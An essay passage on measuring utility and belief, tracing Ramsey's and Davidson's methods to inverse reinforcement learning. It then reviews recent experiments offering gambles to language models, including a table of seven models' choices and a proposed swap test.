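Some of the differences favour joint inference over Ramsey's method. Ramsey made no allowance for error, which caused Davidson years of trouble. The softmax rule allows for error, and it satisfies the definition of utility that Davidson and Marschak tried in 1958, in which more reliable choices indicate larger differences in utility. A program that watches people can also learn from decisions that matter to them, such as which route to take home, without anyone having to explain an imaginary gamble.

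The two approaches are also compatible. A program that can ask questions could offer the woman the coin toss and use her answer as one more observation, though the coin would still have to be ethically neutral.

There is little evidence that Ramsey directly influenced this work. Neither Evans and colleagues nor Armstrong and Mindermann cite Ramsey or Davidson. Baker and colleagues say that the classical theory of expected utility inspired the planning model they use, which is at most an indirect connection. Helzner does cite Ramsey, but for the idea that incoherent beliefs expose a person to certain loss, not for his method of measurement. Missing citations can't rule out influence, especially since expected utility is now common knowledge in several fields. On the available evidence, though, Ramsey anticipated the structure of the problem and one way to solve it, and later researchers reached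 their methods by other routes.

### Offering gambles to language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about gambles, so researchers can again design the choices. A model that starts each conversation afresh also has no record of its earlier answers, which avoids a problem Davidson and Marschak faced with subjects who could remember theirs.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses two kinds of choice. In the first, a model chooses between a stated percentage chance of $100 and a chance of $100 described in words, such as "probably". If the model switched from one option to the other at 70 percent, the experimenter would record "probably" as 70 percent. The prize is the same in both options, so its utility cancels out.

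The second kind varies the prizes. In one series, a model chooses between a gamble with a 30 percent chance of $40 and $10 otherwise, and another with a 10 percent chance of a larger prize and $5 otherwise. The larger prize rises in steps from $68 to $1,700. The first gamble pays $19 on average, so a model that maximized its average payment would switch when the larger prize reached $150. A model that switched later might have diminishing marginal utility or might give a 10 percent chance too little weight, and one switching point isn't enough to tell which.

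*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) also states the probabilities to the model. It asks the model how much it would pay for a gamble on $100, $50 or nothing, and which of two such gambles it would choose. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, this measures utility correctly only if the model acts on the stated probabilities.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often seven models chose a gamble over a sure option. The columns show whether the gamble's average payment was higher than the sure option, lower, or the same:

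| Model | Higher | Lower | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

Six of the seven mostly followed average payments and usually refused a gamble when the averages were equal. This caution could reflect diminishing marginal utility, a dislike of gambling, or a tendency to give the better outcome less weight than its probability, among other things. The caution also varied between experiments. GPT-5 nano took 44 percent of the equal-average gambles in another condition, but none of the equal-average gambles in a second study, where every gamble could bring a loss. Treating any of these figures as a measure of a lasting preference would be risky.

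Helzner offered GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices about insurance claims and about draws from urns. He varied each model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. In two of the four combinations of model and task, he found a clear pattern in how closely the choices followed expected utility. Because the choices barely separated beliefs from utilities, we can't infer from the results what either model believed about the claims. Researchers can also ask a model for a probability directly, but the model may not act on its answer. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) addresses that problem.

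Nobody seems to have published a swap test on a language model. The test would be easy to run, for example with gambles on a die marked ZOJ and ZEJ. The experimenter would have to vary the order and labels of the options, because a habit of choosing the first one could look like a belief about the die. The experimenter would also have to check separately that the die was neutral.

Finding a prize for a model is a harder problem, because the Stanford students took their winnings home, but a model offered $100 in a prompt receives nothing. Its choices might reflect its preferences, or only what it has learned about how people answer such questions. An experimenter could instead use outcomes that do happen to the model, such as which of two tasks it has to do next, and check whether its choices between gambles on those tasks fit a single scale.
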